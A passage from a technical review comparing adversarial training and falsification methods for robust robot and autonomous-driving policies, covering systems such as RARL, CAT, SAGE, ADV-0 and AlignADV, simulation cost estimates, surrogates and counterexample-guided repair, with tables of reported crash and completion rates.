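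Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. Without any disturbance, the best policy's reward was 7% to 8% higher than ordinary training achieved on two of the five tasks, and about the same on the other three. The new policies also performed better when the team changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground. The adversary could change neither, so this tested robustness to unfamiliar conditions. The team also trained new adversaries against the finished policies, but the new adversaries pushed on the robot in the same way as the originals.

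### How the game can go wrong

A policy can't learn from an adversary so strong that every action ends in the same crash, because every action then gets the same reward. Pinto and colleagues warn about this and limit the force their adversary can use. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the two-player method to driving and notes that an adversary whose reward is the exact opposite of the driving policy's almost always does best with the largest disturbance allowed. The paper adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, so that a large disturbance must do enough damage to outweigh its penalty.

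Training can also cycle, with each new policy beating the latest adversary but losing to the one before. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it leans into the wind and −1 if it leans the other way. When the wind comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the adversary switches back.

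Leaning each way half the time would score 0 on average against either wind, and neither player could then do better by changing strategy. Such an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many situations and actions, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes. But alternating training may never reach it, and ordinary policy networks can't easily represent such a mix of actions because they output one action or a cluster of similar ones.

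Vinitsky and colleagues trained several adversaries from different random starting weights and drew one at random for each run. On simulated robots, new adversaries easily exploited policies trained against a single adversary but were less effective against those trained against a population. Training against a population also improved performance under changed mass and friction, about as much as training with randomly varied mass and friction did. Each additional adversary leaves fewer runs for the others to learn from, so training a larger population equally well takes more runs.

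Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured a finished policy's robustness by how long a new adversary had to train to beat it. In two simple games, the adversary needed more training when the policy had trained against a larger population of opponents.

Driving policies can also become overcautious, or adapt so closely to the adversary that they forget how to drive in ordinary traffic. *ARC* (2021) trained a car to follow another on a highway, with an adversary driving the car in front, and reports both problems when the two had strictly opposed rewards. It adds a second training objective to preserve the original behaviour. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also trains the policy under a constraint meant to stop attacks from pulling it off course, and gives the adversary a goal other than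 the exact opposite of the policy's reward. It reports success rates at least 27.9% better than those of earlier methods.

### Adjusting the strength of the attacks

Newer systems control how aggressive the attacks are during training. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, fine-tuned two copies of a traffic model, one to favour collisions and the other to favour realistic driving. Their system, SAGE, mixes the weights of the two copies:

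mixed weights = (1 − λ) × realistic weights + λ × aggressive weights.

Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the attacks gradually more aggressive without training the traffic model further. As the driving policy improves, SAGE raises λ and attacks more often.

Under SAGE's strongest attacks, the policy trained this way completed 69% of the route and collided in 31% of runs. The policy trained only on recorded traffic completed 62% and collided in 44%. A CAT-trained policy collided in 37% of runs, but it completed only 58% of the route and drove about a fifth more slowly than the policy trained on recorded traffic. Zhang and colleagues had found no such loss of progress, so whether CAT makes a policy overcautious seems to depend on the training setup.

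ADV-0, the system in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), attacks everything the policy's reward covers, including progress and comfort as well as safety. It estimates the reward J that the policy would get against each candidate trajectory and chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to

exp(−J/τ).

The temperature τ sets how strongly ADV-0 favors the worst candidates. If two candidates would leave the policy with rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, ADV-0 picks the more harmful one 7.4 times as often at τ = 0.1, but only 1.04 times as often at τ = 5. τ = 0.1 worked best in the paper's experiments. Almost always choosing the worst candidate gave poorer results, probably because the scenarios were too hard for the policy early in training, while τ = 5 produced nearly random traffic.

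ADV-0 also trains its traffic model to propose more harmful trajectories as the policy improves. Like CAT, it scores candidate trajectories against the policy's recent runs instead of simulating each one. This is faster but misses some of the worst candidates. The policy's average reward was 29.9 on the trajectories chosen this way, compared with 27.6 on the most harmful ones found by simulating every candidate.

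The paper proves a lower bound on the policy's expected reward in real traffic, but the bound is probably too loose to be useful. It subtracts a penalty that grows with the square root of the divergence D between the attacks and ordinary traffic. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, a common setting, the penalty is about 140√D times the highest possible value. The penalty exceeds that value once D passes 0.00005, so the bound is informative only for attacks that hardly differ from ordinary traffic.

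### Leaving out crashes that no driver could avoid

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that the main problem is unsolvable scenes, and their system AlignADV tries to remove them. A rule-based driver that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go attempts each generated scene, which counts as solvable if the driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The team then trained the traffic model to generate solvable scenes more often. An ordinary policy doesn't know where the other vehicles will go, so it may still have no reasonable way out of some "solvable" scenes.

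AlignADV also trains the policy more often on scenes it is likely to fail. A separate network predicts the current policy's chance p of success in each scene, and the system samples scenes in proportion to 1 − p. A scene with a 30% chance of success comes up seven times as often as one with a 90% chance. Without the filter, hopeless scenes would come up most often, because their p is zero.

| Training | Completion, recorded traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Completion, attacks | Crashes, attacks |
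|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 73.7% | 18.7% | 65.8% | 40.3% |
| CAT | 75.7% | 16.0% | 67.7% | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks, random choice of scenes | 77.8% | 14.8% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by predicted failure | 79.3% | 11.8% | 71.7% | 31.4% |

The filter reduced unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20. But the 606 were only 4% of the generated scenes, so unsolvable scenes may be a smaller problem than the paper suggests, unless CAT picks them especially often because it favors likely collisions. The filter alone lowered crash rates by one to three percentage points, little more than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenes by predicted failure lowered crash rates further, mainly in recorded traffic.

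Mei and colleagues also report that AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%. CAT's final rate was 15.95%, so it would never have met a slightly stricter threshold. The 40.6% figure also excludes the simulations used to train the predictor. The paper reports no test against attacks from an outside generator, so we can't tell from the last column whether the policy is harder to defeat in general.

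### Testing with a different search

Nie and colleagues checked whether driving policies resist mainly the kind of search used in training, as Nugent and Deng's networks do. The table gives the collision rate for each combination of training and test attacks.

| Training traffic | Tested on SAGE | Tested on CAT | Tested on rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
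| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Each policy had the lowest collision rate on the attacks it had trained against. Compared with training on recorded traffic only, training with CAT lowered the collision rate by 15.6 points on CAT's own attacks but by only about 7 on the other two kinds. SAGE's improvement was nearly the same on all three kinds, perhaps because its training included attacks of many strengths. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs.

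The ADV-0 paper includes a larger comparison, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five training runs each. These are the crash rates:

| Training traffic | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
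| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

ADV-0's policies did best in every column, and their advantage over policies trained on recorded traffic was about as large on attacks absent from their training (8 to 10 points) as on ADV-0's own attacks (8.5 points). This is the best evidence so far that training against one search can protect a driving policy against others. CAT's benefit on its own attacks was only 5.5 points here, about a third of what Zhang and colleagues had measured, so the benefit depends heavily on the set-up.

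The evidence is still narrow, partly because SAGE, AlignADV and ADV-0 come from overlapping teams, who ran the CAT baseline themselves. All the attacks redirect vehicles in Waymo scenes in the same simulator. Zhang and colleagues note that CAT leaves out attacks by pedestrians and cyclists, and a policy that has learned to handle cut-ins may be no better prepared for a child running into the road. A harder test would attack each trained policy using a different optimiser, such as CMA-ES, with a large search budget.

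Other recent tests are only partly independent of training. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) fine-tuned a policy on traffic from a diffusion model and tested it on new scenes, including some with twice the attack strength, but the same diffusion model generated the test attacks. Do and colleagues retrained four driving models on SPHINX's scenes and tested them on scenes pooled from SPHINX and two competing generators. The success rate of the driving network TransFuser rose from 31% to 88%, compared with 65% after training on scenes from the better competitor. Do and colleagues report results by type of scene, such as sudden braking, not by generator, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from SPHINX's own scenes.

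ADV-0 also tested its policies on dangerous situations from real recordings, which no attack generator had altered. When other vehicles could react, near misses occurred in 63% of scenes with ADV-0, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic only. The near-miss count excludes collisions, but the average shortest time to collision also improved, from 0.59 seconds with recorded traffic only to 0.99 with ADV-0. Fine-tuning with ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two existing planners, from 36% to 26% for PlanTF and from 40% to 31% for SMART.

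Transfer to a separate simulator is less certain. *RiskStage* (2026) fine-tuned three camera-based driving models with different shares of adversarial scenes. On recorded data, where the car's decisions don't change what happens next, all three had the fewest collisions on adversarial scenes when fine-tuned only on such scenes. In closed-loop tests on ten scenes from another simulator, HUGSIM, they scored best when adversarial scenes made up 25% or 50% of the training data. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap for UniAD, another driving network. Training on generated near-collisions greatly improved its planned paths on recorded data but only modestly improved its driving on an independent closed-loop benchmark.

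## The two kinds of search side by side

Training a driving policy on failures found by search combines both kinds of search, so the two overlap. The table shows the usual case for each.

| | Falsification | Search inside adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity optimised | the robustness value ρ of a whole run, as low as possible | the loss on one altered example, as high as possible |
| Allowed set | an operating domain, such as every start delay and walking speed at a crossing | a small neighbourhood of one example |
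| Number of parameters | from three to a few hundred | thousands to millions, one for each colour value |
| Gradients | usually unavailable | usually available |
| Time per query | from a fraction of a second to hours | well under a second |
| Queries per search | up to 1,500 in the yearly competition | often 1 to 20 |
| Stopping rule | the first negative ρ, or the end of the budget | a fixed number of steps |
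| System under test | stays the same | changes after every search |
| If the search finds no failure | failures may remain elsewhere in the domain | a stronger solver may still fool the network on this example |

The search inside adversarial training is limited to a small neighbourhood around each training example, so it can't reach a scene unlike any of those examples. A falsifier can, if the engineer's parameters can describe the scene.

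The properties in the table's rows can also vary independently. The search over rotated images has only three parameters, and KING's search over traffic uses gradients. A tester should therefore choose a solver based on the number of parameters, whether gradients are available and how much computation each query takes, regardless of which field the solver comes from.

### Stopping early and finding nothing

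A falsifier can stop at the first failure it finds, but doing so inside a training loop can prevent progress. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove this using a model with a single weight w. The specification is w − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1, so w must be at least 1. Each round finds a counterexample, then sets w to the smallest value that meets the specification at every counterexample found so far.

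When w starts at 0, a search for the worst violation returns x = 1, and the repair finishes after one round. A search that accepts any violation might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continue with 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. These are all real violations, but w never gets past 1/2 and the repair never ends.

Searches rarely go this badly in practice. When Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for digit recognition and aircraft collision avoidance, accepting the first violation found was usually faster overall than looking for the worst one, which often saved a few rounds but made each round slower.

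Under one definition, a falsifier is a search that reports only real violations but may miss some, and adversarial attacks count as falsifiers. A verifier can also prove that no violation exists. Both kinds of search in the table are falsifiers by this definition, so neither can prove that a system is safe.

Random sampling gives a statistical upper limit on the share of the allowed set that fails. If 1,500 independent random runs contain no failure, that share is below 0.2% with 95% confidence. If ten random rotations of one image all pass, the limit is much weaker, at 26% with the same confidence. A guided search gives no such limit, because each query depends on the results of earlier ones.

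### The cost of simulating inside the training loop

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, and the solver tries 10 candidates for each example in each of 100 passes through the data (epochs). Training then requires 50 million queries. A network that processes 10,000 images per second would take about 83 minutes to process them, while a simulator that needs 30 seconds per run would take about 48 years. One falsification with 1,500 runs would take 12.5 hours on the same simulator.

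Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time. With batches of 128 examples, each weight update needs 1,280 simulations, ten per example. If the candidates are random draws, 1,280 machines can run them all in 30 seconds. Training has about 39,000 updates, so it would take 13.6 days. More machines wouldn't shorten this, because each search uses the weights from the previous update. With a solver that takes its ten steps in sequence, training would take 136 days.

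Other changes reduce the number of simulations itself:

| Set-up | Simulations | Computing time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Full search throughout training | 50 million | 48 years |
| Search in every tenth epoch only | 5 million | 4.8 years |
| A surrogate answers 99% of the queries | 500,000 | 174 days, plus the surrogate |
| Both of these savings | 50,000 | 17 days, plus the surrogate |
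| 400 traffic scenes instead of 50,000 examples | 400,000 | 139 days |
| One falsification | 1,500 | 12.5 hours |

Published systems search less often or reuse what they find. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) calls the falsification toolbox S-TaLiRo once every ten training iterations to produce ten dangerous manoeuvres. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) searches for 16 new scenarios in every iteration, with up to 320 simulations for each scenario, or 5,120 per iteration. It keeps the latest 1,024 scenarios for training, so each one stays in use for 64 iterations. By then, the policy may have learned to handle the scenario, which would no longer be a worst case.

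### Why surrogates go stale

The surrogate rows in the table assume that the surrogate stays accurate, but a surrogate of a complete simulation predicts ρ for one version of the driving policy. Suppose the surrogate learns that this version hits pedestrians who step out after 2 to 3 seconds. If the next updates fix that fault but create a new one at 4 seconds, the surrogate still directs the search to delays of 2 to 3 seconds. Checking its suggestions in the real simulator exposes the false alarms but not the new fault.

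Refitting the surrogate can take more time than it saves. For the automatic transmission, Kundu and colleagues used about 4,000 simulations and four hours of training to build their neural surrogate. At 30 seconds per simulation, building it would take about 37 hours. Rebuilding it after each of 100 epochs would take 156 days, and rebuilding it after each of 39,000 updates would take over 160 years, more than three times as long as using no surrogate.

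Dreossi and colleagues describe how an attacker who can only query a classifier trains a substitute network and attacks that instead. If an attack fails on the real classifier, the attacker adds the image to the substitute's training data, with the label the real classifier gave it, and retrains. This corrects the substitute where it was wrong and takes less work than rebuilding it, but it works best on a target that stays the same. If the target is a changing policy, the older labels gradually become wrong too.

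It may be better to model only what training leaves unchanged, such as the car's physics, and run the current policy inside that model. Weight updates don't make such a model out of date, but they may lead the policy into situations that the model's data did not cover. If weaknesses change only gradually, another option is a predictor that takes the stage of training as an input, like the one Uesato and colleagues built for their humanoid.

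### Falsifiers as inner solvers

Falsification's gradient-free search methods can be used in adversarial training when there are only a few dozen parameters to search. The best evidence for this is that CMA-ES was used successfully in training on Nugent and Deng's synthetic scenes. Gradient methods remain the natural choice for searching over thousands of pixel values.

Falsification can also use objectives that describe the whole system's behaviour. Müller and colleagues trained a ship's steering policy to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. When two ships are on course to collide, the one that has to give way must change course clearly and in time. A ship that never meets another satisfies this rule trivially, so the falsifier scores the encounter and the required response separately. It first searches for movements of the other ship that create an encounter,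 then for movements that make the policy break the rule. The other ship must also obey the rules.

In randomly generated traffic, the policy trained without falsification followed the rules in 78% of encounters, and the policies trained with it did so in 89% to 90%. The policies trained with falsification also had more encounters, so they did not improve by staying away from other ships. But the ship reached its goal in only 44% to 47% of runs, down from 75%, partly because it made larger detours. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because the team tuned the training settings for the policy without falsification and reused them for the others.

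CMA-ES, simulated annealing and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best points found so far, gave similar results. The team did not train a policy on the worst of 320 random scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show whether guided search was necessary.

Falsifiers can also provide a stronger test of the finished system. One such test takes 12.5 hours, which is short compared with training, but Nugent and Deng's results show that it should use a different kind of search from the one used in training. Müller and colleagues tested their policies on scenarios from falsifiers, and compliance in encounters was 72% to 73%, compared with 36% without falsification in training. However, those scenarios came from the pools used in training, which favours the policies trained on them.

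### Gradients, attackers and repair for falsification

The most obvious technique for falsification to borrow from adversarial training is the use of gradients. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) uses them to improve individual candidates, while a sampler or global optimiser supplies the starting points. This combination was very useful for finding counterexamples on a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. It makes sense to combine the two because gradients show how to improve a candidate but not whether a worse failure lies elsewhere. However, the tester needs some knowledge of the system's internals, and gradients help mainly when there are many parameters, as in KING.

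A learned attacker, like the adversary that Pinto and colleagues trained, can handle a new scene without another search, but it is difficult to train. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) reports that the attacker's actions vary widely and that tuning its learning settings is tedious. The paper's method limits both problems by building in knowledge of how vehicles behave.

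A learned attacker may also become useless when the system changes. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, studied this with a simulated car whose blind spot shrinks from 30° to 6° over ten versions. The attacker controls a pedestrian. In their experiments, which also included a grid game, training an old attacker further often gave worse results than training a new one from scratch.

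They had more success with a method that keeps the old attackers and trains a new one alongside them. Each attacker estimates the value Q of every possible disturbance, and the method combines the estimates as

Q = w₀Q₀ + w₁Q₁ + … + wₖQₖ,

where Q₀ comes from the new attacker and the weights w depend on the current situation. If an old attacker's advice no longer works in some situation, its weight there can fall towards zero. The method could improve the attacker's performance and shorten its training. Reuse should be easiest inside a training loop, where one version of the policy differs only slightly from the next.

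Adversarial training could also borrow repair within the loop. It usually discards each worst case after one update, so a later update can undo the correction. The repair method that Boetius and colleagues analyse keeps every counterexample as a constraint. They prove that it finishes for linear models and single neurons with suitable specifications, provided each search returns the worst violation. They leave open whether it finishes for ordinary neural networks with a bounded set of inputs.

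Their experiments also combined a fast falsifier with a slow verifier. On a digit classifier, they ran a gradient attack until it found no more counterexamples, and only then called the verifier. The attack was about ten times faster than the verifier, and using it first made the repairs much quicker. A complete driving simulator has no verifier, so a repair loop can stop only when its search stops finding failures.

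Researchers who study adversarial examples also often attack each defence with a method designed to defeat it. Dreossi and colleagues cite a paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten recently proposed defences. A falsifier could test safety measures the same way. When the taxiing aircraft has a monitor that slows it down if an image looks dangerous, the search should look for images that mislead the steering network without triggering the monitor. Running the monitor inside the simulation lets ρ reflect its effect, but the scenario parameters must also include changes that could deceive it.

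Tailored attacks take expert work, and they can still fail. ATheNA's hints for the automatic transmission were written by hand for that one target, but they did not help ATheNA break the speed limit of 120. Results from attacks tailored to different systems are also hard to compare, so using the same search across systems remains useful as a baseline.

### The smallest change that causes a failure

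Some attacks on image classifiers look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label rather than the worst change within a fixed limit. They solve

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the network mislabels x + δ.

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, pose the same question about a controlled system. If θ₀ stands for the system's normal parameters, such as its mass or the strength of its motors, the problem becomes

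minimise ‖δ‖ such that some run with parameters θ₀ + δ has ρ < 0.

One example is a cart that balances a pole. The controller keeps the pole upright with a force of 10 newtons, but the pole falls at 20 newtons. An engineer would like to know how far the force can drift before the pole falls, and small deviations are more likely in practice than large ones.

The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation, and the lower layer runs a falsification on the altered system. The lower layer continues after its first violation because the upper layer uses the lowest ρ to judge how dangerous each deviation is. This makes the search slow. At 12.5 hours per falsification, a search over 100 deviations, the limit used in the experiments, would take 52 days.

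Zhang and colleagues compared CMA-ES with uniform random sampling in the upper layer, running each three times. The table shows five of the systems. Distances are scaled so that parameters in different units can be combined.

| System and controller | Average distance of violations, random | Average distance, CMA-ES | Smallest distance found, random | Smallest distance found, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
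| Water tank, classical | 0.40–0.41 | 0.14–0.26 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Cruise control, learned | 0.42–0.47 | 0.21–0.37 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Lunar lander, learned | 0.40–0.42 | 0.18–0.26 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Lunar lander, classical | 0.44–0.48 | 0.24–0.34 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pole on a cart, classical | 0.53–0.58 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The team judges the searches mainly by average distance, which strongly favours CMA-ES. But the task is to find the smallest violating deviation, and there the advantage of CMA-ES is much less consistent. Of the ten combinations of system and controller in which the searches found violations, CMA-ES found the smallest deviation in seven and random sampling in three.

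Each result is only an upper limit on the smallest dangerous deviation, just as an attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest adversarial perturbation. The search can miss a smaller deviation because the upper layer never tries it or because the lower layer wrongly classifies it as safe. The result also depends on how the parameters are scaled. An engineer has to decide how many newtons of extra force count as much as one kilogram of extra mass, a choice that doesn't arise when every parameter is a pixel value.

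### Solvers from both fields on one problem

Several studies directly compare solvers from the two fields. In KING, the gradient method outperformed the others. This comparison is among the fairest because every search had the same traffic parameters and time limit.

The results of Kundu and colleagues favour falsification. On the 24 requirements that their neural surrogate supports, the pixel attack found violations of 14 and the decision-tree search found 23. Both succeeded on 13, and the attack was faster on five of these, but only because its times exclude building the surrogate. Each solver had a different surrogate, so the comparison tests the surrogates as well as the solvers.

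Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches inside a training loop. They trained policies to follow a car on a highway, with either a learned adversary or S-TaLiRo controlling the car in front. The table gives the average collision rates of ten policies per method in 28,037 tests with recorded traffic and 28,037 with random traffic.

| Training | Emergency braking, recorded | Emergency braking, random | Cruise control, recorded | Cruise control, random |
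|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| S-TaLiRo | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0% | 0% |

The team's explanation is that a learned adversary searches for low-reward situations, which need not be dangerous. That can't be the whole reason for the emergency braking results, because the policy there lost reward only for colliding or driving backwards, exactly what the specification prohibits. A more likely reason is that S-TaLiRo used ρ, which measures how close each run came to a violation, while the learned adversary got a signal only when a violation occurred.

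The learned adversary was also at a disadvantage because it trained for only one iteration after every ten of the driving policy and, unlike S-TaLiRo, could not choose the starting distance between the cars. The result is good evidence that a falsifier can work as an inner solver, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-trained adversary. The team did not run a new falsification against the finished policies, so the zeros in the table apply to ordinary traffic rather than the worst case.
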